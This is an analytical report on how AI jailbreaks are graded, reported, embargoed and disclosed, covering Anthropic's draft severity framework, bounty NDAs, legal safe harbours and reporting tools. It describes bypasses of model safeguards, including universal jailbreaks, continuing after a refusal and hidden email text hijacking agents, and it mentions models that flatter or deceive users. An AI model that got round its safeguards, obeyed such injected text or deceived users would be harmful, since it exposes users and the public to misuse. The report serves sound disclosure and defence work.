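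The two sides partly mean different things by a fix. Google is right that removing the general weakness would take long research, if it is possible at all. But as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, a developer can often block a particular jailbreak soon after learning of it, which is what matters when a finder is deciding whether to report it.

Transluce makes a similar distinction in its policy, treating a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, could help malicious actors do real harm soon, and has a specific, feasible fix. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify, as do a few severe weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biology. Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of most other problems, such as a model's tendency to flatter or deceive users. It considers, among other things, whether the problem is an unsolved scientific one that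 nobody could fix during an embargo.

### How the draft severity scale works

Developers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, so they need to rank them by severity. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of "significant" jailbreaks and to start work on the most severe ones as soon as it confirms how serious they are. The ranking therefore also affects who finds out, and the company may never tell anyone outside about a jailbreak it ranks low.

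Software security has a common scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. AI had no equivalent when the US government and Anthropic disagreed in June about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

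- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to sort it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
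- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and easy to use.

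Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials already teach it.

An assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the model has produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; no fix is expected; or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

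A rule like this is necessary because the scores are added together. A jailbreak that gives attackers only a little help can still move up the scale if it is broad, easy and public. Another might give experts serious help against one important target but get only a moderate total because it is narrow and secret. An assessor can raise the second grade, but nobody can lower the first if it is too high, so the framework leans towards caution.

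In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have given an attacker a large capability gain in December 2021 but would be rated CJS-0 today. The rating changes under the capability gate, even though the model does the same thing, because attackers can now learn about the vulnerability without the model.

The scale therefore measures what the jailbreak adds, which can differ greatly from how dangerous the vulnerability is. In the days after Log4Shell became public, attackers were exploiting it around the world and many organisations had not yet installed the patch. A jailbreak that only got a model to find Log4Shell would have added almost nothing then, because the vulnerability was already public. One that got the model to write a more effective attack might still have added a lot.

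### Weaknesses in the scale

A measure of capability gain is only as reliable as its baseline, meaning the tools that the assessor assumes attackers already have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calls the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

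Anthropic includes other companies' weaker models in the baseline. When it judged the Fable 5 jailbreak this way, it found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The comparison is reasonable, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little. But the draft doesn't make clear whether the baseline includes what other models will do after being jailbroken. If it does, one developer's weak safeguards would lower the grade of jailbreaks at every other company. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, so a developer could argue that a jailbreak of its own model gave attackers nothing they couldn't buy cheaply. Every company could make the same argument about the others' models, and none would then have a severe jailbreak to report.

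Discoverability has a different problem, because the highest and lowest scores can apply to the same technique. Anthropic gives a technique the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak that is very easy to find, but that a trusted reporter has disclosed only to the developer, meets both descriptions. If the assessor gives it 0 because the reporter kept it confidential, the score doesn't reflect the risk that someone else will find it, which is highest for jailbreaks that are easy to find.

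This also rewards silence, because confidentiality lowers the grade, and a lower grade may mean a slower fix and fewer warnings to others. If the technique then leaks, its grade can jump overnight even though the developer has learned nothing new about it. A secret jailbreak is less dangerous than a public one, as defenders of this approach usually argue, but only while it stays secret. CVSS deals with this by separating a vulnerability's basic severity from factors that change over time, such as whether attackers have a working exploit. Assessors of jailbreaks could similarly give two grades, one for the present and one for the day the technique becomes public. The second grade would be a better guide to how urgently the developer should act.

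The scale also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters much more against an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has a similar limitation, and organisations that relied on its basic scores often fixed the wrong things first. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that also considers whether attackers are using the vulnerability and how exposed the affected system is.

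### Developers as their own graders

The most serious weakness is that developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the rubrics are often secret and differ between companies, so one company may care little about the category another treats as most severe. Developers like to advertise that their models survived outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful attack.

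They can also decide what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 SecurityWeek, a trade publication, asked Anthropic about a researcher's public post on Fable 5. A spokesperson replied that the post did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. By this account, the researcher had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and the separate classifiers had stayed in place. This definition is narrower than the one in Anthropic's own draft, though it may be a fair account of the risk. The draft covers ways of bypassing safeguards to unblock even minor undesirable behaviour, and it includes a CJS-0 level for those that give attackers nothing new. Under the spokesperson's definition, a minor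 bypass would not be graded.

The rule that a grade may only be raised from the minimum does little about this, because the same developer sets the four scores that determine the minimum. If the developer scores capability gain as zero, the assessment ends.

Developers have a case for doing the grading themselves. They know how their safeguards work and can check their own records to see whether anyone has used the technique. An outside grader would need to see the full method and perhaps the harmful output, which adds another place where these could leak. These are good reasons to involve the developer, but not to let it make the final decision.

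Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and let finders appeal grades they disagree with to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the overrides, making it easy to spot a company that habitually graded too low. Only disputed cases would need an outside expert, which limits how many people see the dangerous material.

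Few outside checks of this kind exist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Resilient Cyber proposes that an independent standards group control any severity scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers many AI flaws besides jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so has an interest in the outcome. Representatives of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are also founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

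### Biology and later proposals

The CJS framework covers only cyberattacks. For biology, Barton-Cooper and Gleave name BioTIER as an existing standard that developers could draw on when writing a rubric. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) discusses thresholds at which a model's biological capabilities call for extra protection. These thresholds apply to the model as a whole, so a developer would still need a way to grade each jailbreak that gets past the protection.

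One scoring system does apply to individual jailbreaks in biology. 0DIN, a programme that pays people who find flaws in AI models, grades a jailbreak partly by how many models and companies it affects and how easily someone can adapt it to new subjects (*Jailbreak Evaluation*). In March, 0DIN extended the system to cover chemical and biological threats, among other harms (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). The system scores each output from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains, and these scores feed into an overall grade from 0 to 10.

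This avoids the problem of the moving baseline, but it doesn't measure how much an answer helps an attacker. An answer full of prohibited content that is already in textbooks could score higher than a shorter, far more dangerous answer that solved the one step an expert was stuck on. A scale for biology would probably also need a measure of capability gain, and experts to judge it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The ratings are based on the capability a jailbreak provides, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. A shared scale would make it easier to compare companies' grades. But the Forum's members include the companies whose models the system would grade, so finders would still have reason to ask for a grader that doesn't work for any of them.

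## Where can a finder report, and what silence is asked in return?

The leading AI developers pay outsiders for reports of ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account, but their reward programmes generally exclude jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, by August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes specifically for jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons, both companies take only selected applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to share findings without permission. A finder outside these programmes is free to speak, but may get no reply and has no clear protection from legal action.

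### What each developer accepts

OpenAI has three bounty programmes, including the Security Bug Bounty for conventional vulnerabilities in its products and the Safety Bug Bounty for other ways of abusing them. OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March. It covers attacks such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. The programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

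The third programme is private and deals only with universal jailbreaks in biology. In July OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In the spring round, a winning prompt had to get answers to five forbidden biology questions from a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. From 28 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about later changes, so an outsider may not know whether newer models are included. In September OpenAI announced that it would investigate new jailbreaks of its Astra model through a round-the-clock response programme, but did not say how the public could report them.

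Anthropic handles reports of cyber jailbreaks differently from reports of biological and chemical ones. Its programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks is closed. It offered invited testers up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in a 2025 round, both times for universal jailbreaks of safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, after the model's withdrawal and return. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to it without an NDA. Finders may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme pays nothing, and in August it covered only Fable 5.

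Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a biological or chemical jailbreak. This needs qualifying, because although Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its main bug bounty, its rules of May 2026 give an email address for them and ask for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bug bounty reports within three business days and not to sue people who follow the rules, but it's unclear whether either promise covers a jailbreak sent to that address.

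Google pays up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, which leaves finders with the reporting tools inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button produced no acknowledgement, and the form came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe a method that works on many questions, as opposed to a single bad answer. Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no other way to report them to the company.

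SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has an email address for reporting jailbreaks, while xAI offered $250 to $20,000 for reports of security flaws in its products. The company promises on its website to take every safety report seriously (xAI's *Trust & Safety*). In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the jailbreak address, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, and received only an automatic reply. One screenshot was redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon.

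This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have acted on it without replying. But a finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether the developer has fixed the jailbreak, so they don't know when they can safely discuss it in public.

### What the confidentiality terms forbid

OpenAI's first bounty programme required participants to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, as Fortune (2023) reported. Its biology programme is stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all "prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. "Findings" would seem to include a jailbreak's existence and severity, and "communications" would include OpenAI's replies, so a participant could not reveal that OpenAI had rejected a report or taken six months to act on it.

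Anthropic's closed programme forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Unlike an ordinary embargo, this ban has no end date, so without that consent a participant may never be able to reveal even which model was affected.

These terms also make it hard to warn anyone else at risk. Suppose a participant in OpenAI's programme finds a prompt that gets weapons instructions from GPT-5.6, then discovers that it also works on Google's Gemini. Google needs the prompt to fix its model, but OpenAI's NDA covers it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, because the terms don't clearly allow a finder to share a jailbreak that affects several companies. A careful person will probably stay silent unless OpenAI gives permission.

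A finder bound by an NDA must also ask the company whose safeguards failed before warning a government body such as Britain's AISI, which could check whether other models are vulnerable. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a serious danger to the authorities, but few independent researchers could afford the lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to explicitly allow finders to tell governments and other affected developers.

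Anthropic already allows some of this in other programmes. Under its main bug bounty, finders must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone that a vulnerability exists. They may still report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, and Anthropic says it will never try to restrict this. In May 2026 it changed the rules for Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model for cybersecurity work. Quartz (2026) reported that partners can now share the vulnerabilities they find with regulators, industry bodies and the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. These are software flaws, which are often easier to fix than a jailbreak, but the change makes it harder to argue that such exceptions are unworkable.

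### The argument over NDAs

The main argument for an NDA, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, is that it keeps a jailbreak from attackers until the developer can block it. In biology and chemistry, the weapons instructions from a successful test also remain dangerous after the jailbreak is blocked. Some rounds gave testers access to unreleased safeguards, and most companies would want a contract before allowing that. An NDA also gives the company a legal remedy if a tester takes the reward and then sells the method.

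Anthropic keeps its biological and chemical programme closed and its cyber programme open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure is a likelier explanation than the lasting danger of weapons instructions. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, which gave the company a strong reason to show that it had a credible way of receiving cyber reports. The danger could still explain the policy, because nobody can recall a recipe for a chemical weapon, but a software maker can usually patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals.

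Both explanations may be partly right. But the danger of the instructions justifies secrecy only about the prompts and the answers. It does not explain why a tester is forbidden to say, after the fix, that a jailbreak once existed.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially if the work might go unrewarded. Security researchers have made similar complaints for years. TechTarget reported in 2023 that NDAs deprive finders of public credit and let vendors fix flaws without telling the people who were exposed. Under coordinated disclosure, by contrast, finders could privately warn other affected parties even during the embargo.

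NDAs may also deter the people developers most need. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their reports. One wrote that the work was in their area of interest but an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away. Still, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on the social network X instead, which is what NDAs are supposed to prevent. Anthropic has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

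A finder who wants both money and the freedom to publish has few options. 0DIN, the third-party bounty programme, accepts reports about any company's models, and Longpre and colleagues list it among the systems that allow public disclosure. But 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists a reward of $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaking a model's safeguards, at most a fiftieth of what OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak in biology.

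### Legal exposure and safe harbour

People who look for jailbreaks usually have to break the developer's usage policy, which forbids asking a model for help with weapons or cyberattacks, even as a test. The developer can close their account or, in principle, sue them for breach of contract.

Some finders also worry about computer-misuse law. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to certain information do not exceed authorised access merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own account has therefore probably broken a contract but not this law. The risk is greater if the test goes further, for example by hijacking an AI agent and opening another customer's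 files.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether getting a model to describe a weapon counts as security research. US copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections, and Longpre and colleagues describe its exemptions for researchers as limited.

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith finders from legal action. Anthropic's bug bounty includes one, but finders must exploit a vulnerability only as much as needed to prove it, obey all applicable laws, and not demand payment as a condition of reporting. Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith. Its promise cannot bind a prosecutor, or another company whose systems the finder also tested. Jailbreaks are outside the scope of that bounty, so a finder who reports one can't be sure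 of any protection.

In 2024, Longpre and others proposed a broader safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because researchers who lose access can't repeat a test or check whether a fix works. In Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and a larger group combined protections for researchers with a checklist for responsible testing and reporting. They also called for bounties that cover more kinds of flaws and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

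An attacker whose account has been suspended can also claim to be a researcher. The claim is more credible if the person stopped once they had proved the flaw, kept records and reported it promptly, and much weaker if they kept collecting weapons instructions for weeks without telling anyone. To help tell researchers from attackers, a developer could also register researchers before they start, but this would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident.

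### Why a company may prefer not to know

A company that doesn't answer reports may have too few people to read them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it may also fear lawsuits. Someone harmed with a model's help might sue the developer for negligence (failing to take reasonable care), which is easier to prove if the developer knew about the danger.

If a finder reports a jailbreak in March and a criminal uses it in June, the victim can use the report to argue that the company had three months to act. Without the report, the company could say it had no reason to expect the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

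The evidence that developers worry about liability is stronger than the evidence that this worry leads them to ignore reports. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. Yet OpenAI was already running a jailbreak bounty when it backed the bill, and has since made the bounty permanent.

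Ignoring reports is also a poor legal defence. A court may treat deliberate ignorance as carelessness, and an email to a company's published safety address is a record even if no one answers it. Each missed report also leaves the company with a flaw that could cause a lawsuit. Fear of liability probably has more effect on smaller decisions, such as whether to open a new reporting channel, confirm in writing that a jailbreak works, or grade it as severe.

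### One report for several recipients

Finders who are free to disclose a vulnerability publicly still need to know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and that fewer still had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems let finders stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The reporting forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's security programme to 53 for MITRE, a US non-profit that collects reports of attacks on AI.

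Someone who finds a jailbreak is worse off than these counts suggest. The nine systems that allow disclosure include the security programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are mainly for other kinds of flaws. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content did not offer anonymity, public disclosure or coordination. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a finder might spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations.

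Their tool, FLARE-AI, replaces these with a single form. After a few screening questions, the finder fills in six to 30 fields, and the tool turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. If the finder names a particular model, the tool suggests its developer and any relevant security agencies, coordinators and databases. The tool is designed to send the report to whichever of these the finder chooses, by email or directly into the recipient's system. Finders can also download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, so a break-in would not expose a collection of unfixed jailbreaks, although each recipient would still hold a copy.

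According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a finder can report to CERT/CC through VINCE, the platform it uses for software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's staff and a specialist AI incident team review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software vulnerability. A lone finder whose email to a developer got only an automatic reply might do better if CERT/CC makes the contact.

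FLARE-AI's early uptake is hard to judge because Zhu and colleagues gave no figures for how many people had used it when they released it on 1 July 2026. At that point it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. They would like an independent clearinghouse that also grades jailbreaks and pays finders. Neither FLARE-AI nor such a clearinghouse could release a finder from an existing contract, so someone who found a jailbreak under OpenAI's NDA would still need the company's permission to send it to CERT/CC.

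## How long should a finding stay secret, and what may be published afterwards?

An embargo on a software vulnerability usually ends when a patch is released or, failing that, after a deadline of a few weeks or months. A jailbreak may never get a complete fix, and a dangerous capability is often part of what makes a model useful. If everyone waited until the danger was over, some findings would stay secret forever. An embargo on these findings therefore has to end on some other event, and it can end at different times for different parts of a finding. The public might learn of a flaw's existence and severity within weeks and read an outline of the method months later, but never see the harmful outputs.

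### Starting and ending an embargo on a jailbreak

The secrecy period should start when the developer receives a report detailed enough to reproduce the jailbreak. If it started only when the developer confirmed the jailbreak, a company could delay publication by not answering. Even well-connected finders have little control over how quickly developers act. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that these companies dispute its severity ratings and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

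A deadline is the simplest way to end the embargo. Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after telling the developer of a publicly available system about a security vulnerability. If it reported a universal jailbreak on 1 September, it would publish by 31 October, unless both sides agreed to an extension and the developer was making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. But if the developer was slow and the jailbreak still worked on day 60, publishing it would endanger the public. Transluce could instead use its exception for harmful details and announce only that the model has an unfixed jailbreak, how severe it is and when the developer learned of it. This would embarrass the company without helping attackers much, though a company used to embarrassment may not hurry to fix the problem.

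A successful test of the developer's fix is a better reason to publish an outline than the passing of a set date, provided the two sides agree beforehand what counts as success. Jailbreaks work only some of the time, so a few failed attempts after a fix prove little. If 20 attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. It takes about 300 straight failures to lower that limit to 1%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and covers only the wordings tested, so the testers should include some that the developer has never seen.

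They should also repeat the test when the developer releases a new model. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that, across three successive Claude models, 130 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN also promotes its own scanning tool in the article, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the results suggest that developers are making progress and that a known jailbreak can keep working on later models.

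Evidence that attackers are using a software vulnerability usually shortens the embargo, because victims who know about the flaw can install a workaround or switch the product off. For a jailbreak, the case for early disclosure depends on who the victims are. A business whose AI agent obeys instructions hidden in emails can disable the agent. A hospital attacked by criminals using a jailbroken model can't block the jailbreak, and seeing the exact prompt wouldn't help it. In that case, the finder and developer should quickly tell the authorities and publicly acknowledge the misuse, but they have no reason to release the prompt before the developer has blocked it.

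A leak should end the embargo only for the information that has leaked. Once an exact prompt is circulating, staying silent about it protects nobody and prevents the finder from helping others test their models. If there is only a rumour, confirming it may tell attackers where to look. Any weapons instructions that the prompt produced should stay secret even if the prompt itself is widely known.

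The length of the embargo should also depend on how hard the jailbreak was to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Keeping one of those jailbreaks secret for a year would achieve little, since an attacker could easily assemble another. A method that took specialists months to develop is much more likely to stay secret, so a longer embargo does more good.

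### How Transluce, 0DIN and OpenAI decide

Transluce's 60-day limit applies only to what it calls security vulnerabilities. It handles what it calls behavioural flaws case by case, and also considers whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages its users' delusions, for example, attackers gain little from hearing about it, while users can switch to a safer product, so publishing at once may protect more people than waiting.

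The boundary between the two categories is less clear for some flaws. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural flaw, but an abuser could exploit a detailed account of how a model assists with it. Transluce can withhold those details, so much depends on its judgement in each case.

Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that has punished researchers or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives companies a reason to treat finders well, but it puts some of the risk on the users of an uncooperative company's model. Where Transluce has tested a model under a binding NDA, it promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the contract allows. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its silence about a model means it found nothing.

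Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN has no deadline for publishing flaws in models. Under its terms of October 2026, 0DIN publishes such a flaw once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. A finder who has signed a contract must keep the details confidential until then. For flaws in applications built on models, 0DIN gives the vendor up to 120 days. If it can't reach the vendor after three attempts in two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

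In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% were public. The public entries give a severity grade and a sentence or two about how the method works. 0DIN offers its customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden reports.

Customers can use this access to test their own products against attacks that still work, and the income presumably helps to pay finders. A fixed deadline would also force 0DIN to publish some jailbreaks that no developer had managed to block. But 0DIN alone decides when a flaw is harmless enough to publish, and it can keep selling access to the flaw until then. Each extra customer also makes a leak more likely. Secrecy may be fragile anyway, because different people can find the same flaw. 0DIN already allows for this by paying the second person to report a low-severity flaw half the bounty, and the third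 a fifth. 0DIN could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the affected models, severity and reporting date of each hidden flaw, much as Google Project Zero does soon after it reports a software vulnerability.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other companies' software, ties publication to events rather than a strict timetable. OpenAI normally waits for the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if there is credible evidence of attacks, or if the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently. These triggers are sensible, and would suit jailbreaks too if publication were limited to the less dangerous layers. The NDA for OpenAI's own biology bounty appears to give finders no such right if OpenAI is slow to act.

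### Pliny's announcement without a method

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking leading AI models, usually favours openness. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes Pliny as the leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers devoted to "radical transparency". In July 2026, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method, citing the political climate.

The events of June probably help explain this. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it, SecurityWeek reported, and Anthropic denied that this was a true jailbreak. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model. 0DIN blamed Pliny's post for the order, but Anthropic attributes it to a separate report by researchers at Amazon. Either way, a finder had reason to fear that publishing a jailbreak could lead the government to take a model away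 from everyone.

An announcement like Pliny's warns the public that a model's safeguards may be weaker than they look, but people can judge the claim only by the finder's record, which the developer may dispute. Attackers also learn that a search for a jailbreak might succeed. This helps them only modestly, since AISI and others had already reported universal jailbreaks in leading models, but it helps more if the announcement names the model or hints at the type of method.

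The announcement is also more valuable if the finder has privately told the developer, who can then work on a fix while the public knows to be careful. Otherwise, attackers have a reason to start looking for the jailbreak and the developer doesn't know what to block. Without publishing a prompt, a finder can make the announcement more useful by stating whether the developer has the method, which model and date the claim covers, which harmful subjects the jailbreak works for, and how many attempts succeeded.

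### What developers publish about dangerous capabilities

A developer can't patch a dangerous capability the way it can block a jailbreak. It can delay the model's release, restrict access or add safeguards, but the capability will still be available to anyone who steals the model or gets past the safeguards. The details of the finding may therefore never become safe to publish.

Delaying publication reduces the danger less in biology than in cybersecurity, where software makers can at least patch the holes that a model finds. If a test shows that a model can solve a step that usually stops amateur weapon makers, publishing the step and the model's answer would help other amateurs no matter how long publication was delayed.

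Developers therefore publish their conclusions without much of the evidence, usually in a system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards that accompanies its release. A developer can report that a model crossed a danger threshold, what kind of test was used and how the model compared with human experts, without printing the questions or answers. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened browser conveys the danger without including any of the code. Developers also have a scientific reason to keep test questions private, because later models might learn the answers from the published text, which would spoil the test.

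Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, announcing in April 2026 that it would not release the model because of concerns about its cyber capabilities, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). Selected partners could still use it for defence. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that the successor, Mythos 5, is also restricted and has slightly greater cyber capability. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but it also prevents most researchers from testing the claim that justified the restriction.

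A developer could have reasons to overstate or understate how dangerous its model is. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a warning, but it also advertises how powerful the company's technology is. A company that wants to release a model may instead prefer tests that make the model look safe.

Some claims leave evidence that others can examine. Space Daily reports that Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some of them up to 20 years old. Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, can check each one against its own code, and outsiders can study the fixes because that code is public. The fixes are good evidence that the vulnerabilities were real, but weaker evidence of how much the model did without human help or how easily a criminal could have done the same.

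Claims about an open-weight model are much easier to check. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, summarises a test of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI used 285 hacking challenges from an existing training platform and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. Other researchers can download the model and try to repeat the test, but attackers can download it too.

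### How outsiders can check what they cannot see

One solution is to let an independent reviewer see the secret evidence and report on it. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as British prime minister, argues in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access to test the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on a computer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI used variants of the models that don't refuse harmful requests, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

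Burges Salmon also reports that CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker remotely control a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The public can learn a lot from these facts, which don't include a working attack.

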